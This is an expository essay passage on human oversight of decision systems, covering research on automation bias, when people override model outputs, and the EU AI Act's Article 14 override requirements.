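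In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. People with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

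In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the model's weights made people correct its price estimate less, as before. With the warning, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

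The participants were members of the public valuing apartments, so specialists might do better. The experiments also showed people the weights while they judged individual cases, whereas the inspection requirement is about checking a model before anyone relies on it. The researchers had done that check themselves. They read the weights, saw where the model would fail, and chose the apartment with three bathrooms for that reason.

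Doctors may be more likely to follow a language model's advice, right or wrong, when they think its sources support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted 77% of its correct recommendations, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted only 35% of its incorrect ones, compared with 92% otherwise.

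If the citations caused both changes, they added 43 percentage points to the physicians' uptake of good advice and took 57 points from their resistance to bad advice. In cases where the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, citations would then raise accuracy only if the model is right more than 57% of the time. Causation may also have run the other way, since physicians already persuaded by an answer may be readier to judge that a source supports it.

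People show *automation bias* when they follow a system's output despite available evidence against it. Explanations do not reliably prevent it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Wrong scores in a child welfare office

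A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided some evidence of what trained staff do when a real child may be in danger, which experiments can't show. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the tool displayed wrong scores because it calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often recording them as zero.

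*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among reports that belonged in the highest-risk group rose from 58% to 71%.

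They also went against the tool more often when it was wrong. The fault could lead to two kinds of automation bias: missing a problem the system failed to flag (an *omission error*) and acting on a false alarm (a *commission error*).

Workers investigated many reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports in the first group and 15% of those in the second, so the workers' suspicions were often justified.

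People using the tool were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool placed in the highest-risk group, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. At lower scores, they did not clearly correct overestimates.

The workers had no explanation of the score, but they had heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers trained after its introduction might not do as well. The researchers also suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

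This is the best evidence here for decision overrides in real work, but most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned. The county also had results only for the cases it investigated, so the data can't show how many children the workers wrongly left without help.

### Limits on how far people can adjust a forecast

People can also override too much. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, many prefer their own judgement even when that judgement is worse, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control would make them more willing to use an imperfect model.

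Participants predicted how high school students had ranked in a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. They earned more for accurate forecasts and knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely, 73% did. Participants' own forecasts were much worse than the model's, so those who could adjust its forecasts made smaller errors on average because more of them chose it.

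People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by 10 or 5 points, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2.

In a third study, 818 people each tried a forecasting method and then chose one for a second round. The table shows the average error in that round.

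| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model without adjustments | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecast | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows is not significant, so limited adjustments had no clear effect. Unlimited adjustments made the forecasts worse. People chose their own method, which could distort this comparison. But among those who had first used the fixed model, a random half were then offered the option of limited adjustments and the rest were offered unlimited ones. Those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors.

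Differences in the information people had may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from Allegheny County. The forecasters had the same nine facts as the model, so they had little to add, while the call workers had heard the call and could see correct records. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits on changing a model's estimates may be a mistake when people have important information that the model lacks. For example, if a model estimates an asthmatic's risk of dying at home at 5% and the true risk is 20%, a doctor who can change the estimate by only 2 percentage points cannot correct it.

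### Comparing the combination with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

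| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but when the AI was better than the people, they usually made its results worse. Explanations from the system made no significant difference.

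One set of experiments used the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

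The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so these results are mostly about overriding decisions. The results varied widely between experiments, and few experiments divided the work so that the person and the system each did only what they were better at. The average result was negative for tasks with fixed options and positive for creating text or images, though the positive average could have been due to chance.

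*AI Consilium* reports much the same pattern in randomised trials with doctors and newer models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they gave their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors with the AI again had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

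All of these trials used written cases. In a hospital, a doctor can examine the patient and may learn something missing from the model's input, which should make overrides more useful than they were in the trials.

### Why accuracy makes overriding harder

The more accurate a system is, the fewer mistakes there are for people to correct, and the more correct outputs there are for them to spoil. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its wrong outputs that people override, and f the share of its right outputs that they override. If there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. Then

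share of overrides that are mistaken = f(1 − e) ÷ [f(1 − e) + he].

The table shows the effect on 10,000 cases if people override 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Both rates are invented.

| System's error rate | Good overrides | Mistaken overrides | Share mistaken | Errors without overrides | Errors with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 25% | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 61% | 500 | 675 |
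| 1% | 60 | 495 | 89% | 100 | 535 |

The people in the table are equally skilled in every row. They remove 40% of the worst system's errors, but with the best system they end up with more than five times as many errors as it would make alone. Overrides reduce errors only if people correct more wrong outputs than they replace right ones, which is when h × e > f(1 − e). At this level of skill, the system must be wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. For overrides to reduce errors in a system with a 1% error rate, people would have to override fewer than about 0.6% of its right outputs.

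In practice, people may override a more accurate system less often, but if that is because they have stopped checking, they will also catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose they override only 0.5% of the most accurate system's right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones. They would then make about 50 mistaken overrides and 20 good ones, so total errors would still rise from 100 to about 130.

Counting errors equally can be misleading, though. Suppose the 10,000 cases are patients the system would send home, 100 of them wrongly, and doctors can override it only by admitting a patient. At the original rates, the doctors prevent 60 dangerous discharges and cause 495 unnecessary admissions, or about 8 for each patient protected. A hospital could reasonably accept that, even though 89% of the overrides are mistaken and overall accuracy falls.

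### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make decision overrides compulsory for many systems, however accurate they are. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those that employers use to select job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

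- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

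An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety law.

Article 14 does not require a knowledge override, which would let a person change what the system holds. A bank could meet the article's override requirement by letting a loan officer reverse each unfair refusal, even if the system went on to refuse the next similar applicant. Other parts of the Act do require companies to correct systems that break its rules.

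Letting people override an output is much easier than helping them know when to do it. A general reminder about automation bias may not be enough. The warning that helped people value apartments appeared beside the unusual case and described what was odd about it.

### Trials of knowledge overrides

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people overriding a system's decisions. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which specialists edited the model itself and researchers then measured whether the people affected by its decisions did better. A physician edited the sepsis model, but researchers did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

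*Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (2023) combines rules written by people with rules learned from data. In its demonstration, a program learns to recognise winning positions in noughts and crosses. Its median accuracy was 59% when it learned from data alone and 100% when it also received all eight correct rules. The researchers took those rules from the known answer, so the result shows how much a program can gain from perfect knowledge, but not how often specialists would supply a wrong rule.

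The results on decision overrides may not apply to knowledge overrides. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients wrongly sent home in the earlier example are asthmatics, and the system is wrong about every asthmatic it would send home. Doctors who catch 60% of its mistakes would protect 48 of the 80. One correct change to the rule for asthma would protect all 80, and specialists could spend a week on it. But a mistaken change would also apply to every asthmatic.

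A trial could start with models that contain both planted faults and surprising patterns that are true. Specialists would edit some copies and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers could then count how many faults the specialists repaired and how many true patterns they damaged. They would also need to test the edited and unedited copies on outcomes from the setting where people will use the model, which the pneumonia study lacked.
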